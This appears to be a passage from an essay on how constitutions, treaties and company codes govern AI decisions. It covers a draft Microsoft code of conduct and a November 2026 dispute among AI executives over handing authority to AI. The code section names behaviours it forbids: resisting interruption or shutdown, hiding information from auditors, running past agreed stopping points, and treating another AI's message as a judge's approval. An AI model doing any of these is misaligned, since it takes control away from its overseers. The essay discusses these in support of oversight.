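Constitutions are much harder to amend than ordinary laws. Australia, for example, would need a referendum to allow a machine to be a federal judge. But constitutions seldom regulate how office-holders decide, so they offer little protection against a human who merely signs off on a machine's decisions. The difficulty of amending them also makes mistakes hard to correct. If AI judges turned out to be clearly better at deciding small debt cases, a country whose constitution reserved every ruling for humans might take decades to change it.

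Only a treaty addresses competition between states directly, since each gives up an advantage on condition that the others do too. But compliance can be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other. States can also leave. In 2025, five European countries bordering Russia gave notice that they were withdrawing from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia had never joined. If the main military powers stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, its members would face the same pressure to leave. The Geneva talks on these weapons have not yet produced a binding text, and the nuclear powers' promises to keep humans in control of launch decisions are mostly political commitments, not legal ones.

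### Rules that AI companies write for their models

A company's conduct rules for its models differ from all of these because they can be built into the model itself. The model could then refuse to help a judge break a guideline, even if the breach might otherwise never be found out.

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, describes its main provisions. The code ranks above the deploying organisation's policies, which rank above the user's preferences. A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and must not hide information from human auditors. When it works by itself, it must have an agreed stopping point and may not continue past it without new authorisation. It must fail at a task rather than meaningfully violate the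 code to succeed.

Under another clause, messages from other AI systems carry no authority by default. If one program sends another a message saying that a judge has approved an order, the second should not treat the message as the judge's approval.

These provisions protect people's ability to stop a machine, but they do not reserve any particular decision for humans. A model could follow all of them while drafting every criminal sentence a court hands down. The code also covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft says it does not yet use the draft in training and will publish a revision to guide models from 2027. It calls the code a "north star", not a guarantee of how its models behave now.

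A company can write stricter rules than any parliament has passed and apply them in every country where it sells. But it can also change them without a vote, and a customer who dislikes them can buy from someone else, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic asked for limits on military use. Company rules are therefore weakest where rivals gain most by not following them.

### The dispute of November 2026

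The rules also depend on what the people who run these companies want. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (25 November 2026), Mills cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, who said some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. She also quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to leave decisions to AI where lives or safety were at stake. She noted that he had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

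Leaders of rival companies had been arguing for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Anthropic told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

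Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its original report.

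The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reported that Amodei had not addressed his past remarks, while Castro writes that Amodei pointed to earlier essays and interviews in favour of democratic oversight. Both accounts can be right if Amodei cited different remarks from those Mills had quoted.

He also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him. The charge has some merit, since all these companies sell systems that do more and more work unsupervised.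 But all of them, including Anthropic, benefit commercially from appearing to be on the public's side.

Castro suggests that the two sides are closer than they sound. Altman has called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and Amodei's stated position on lawmaking and elections is much the same. It is harder to tell where they disagree on most other reserved decisions, because these involve both governing and completing a task. Sentencing a burglar, refusing a disability claim and choosing a target are all tasks with a beginning and an end, but each also uses the state's power over a person. The executives' quoted remarks don't settle who should decide those cases if a machine does it better.
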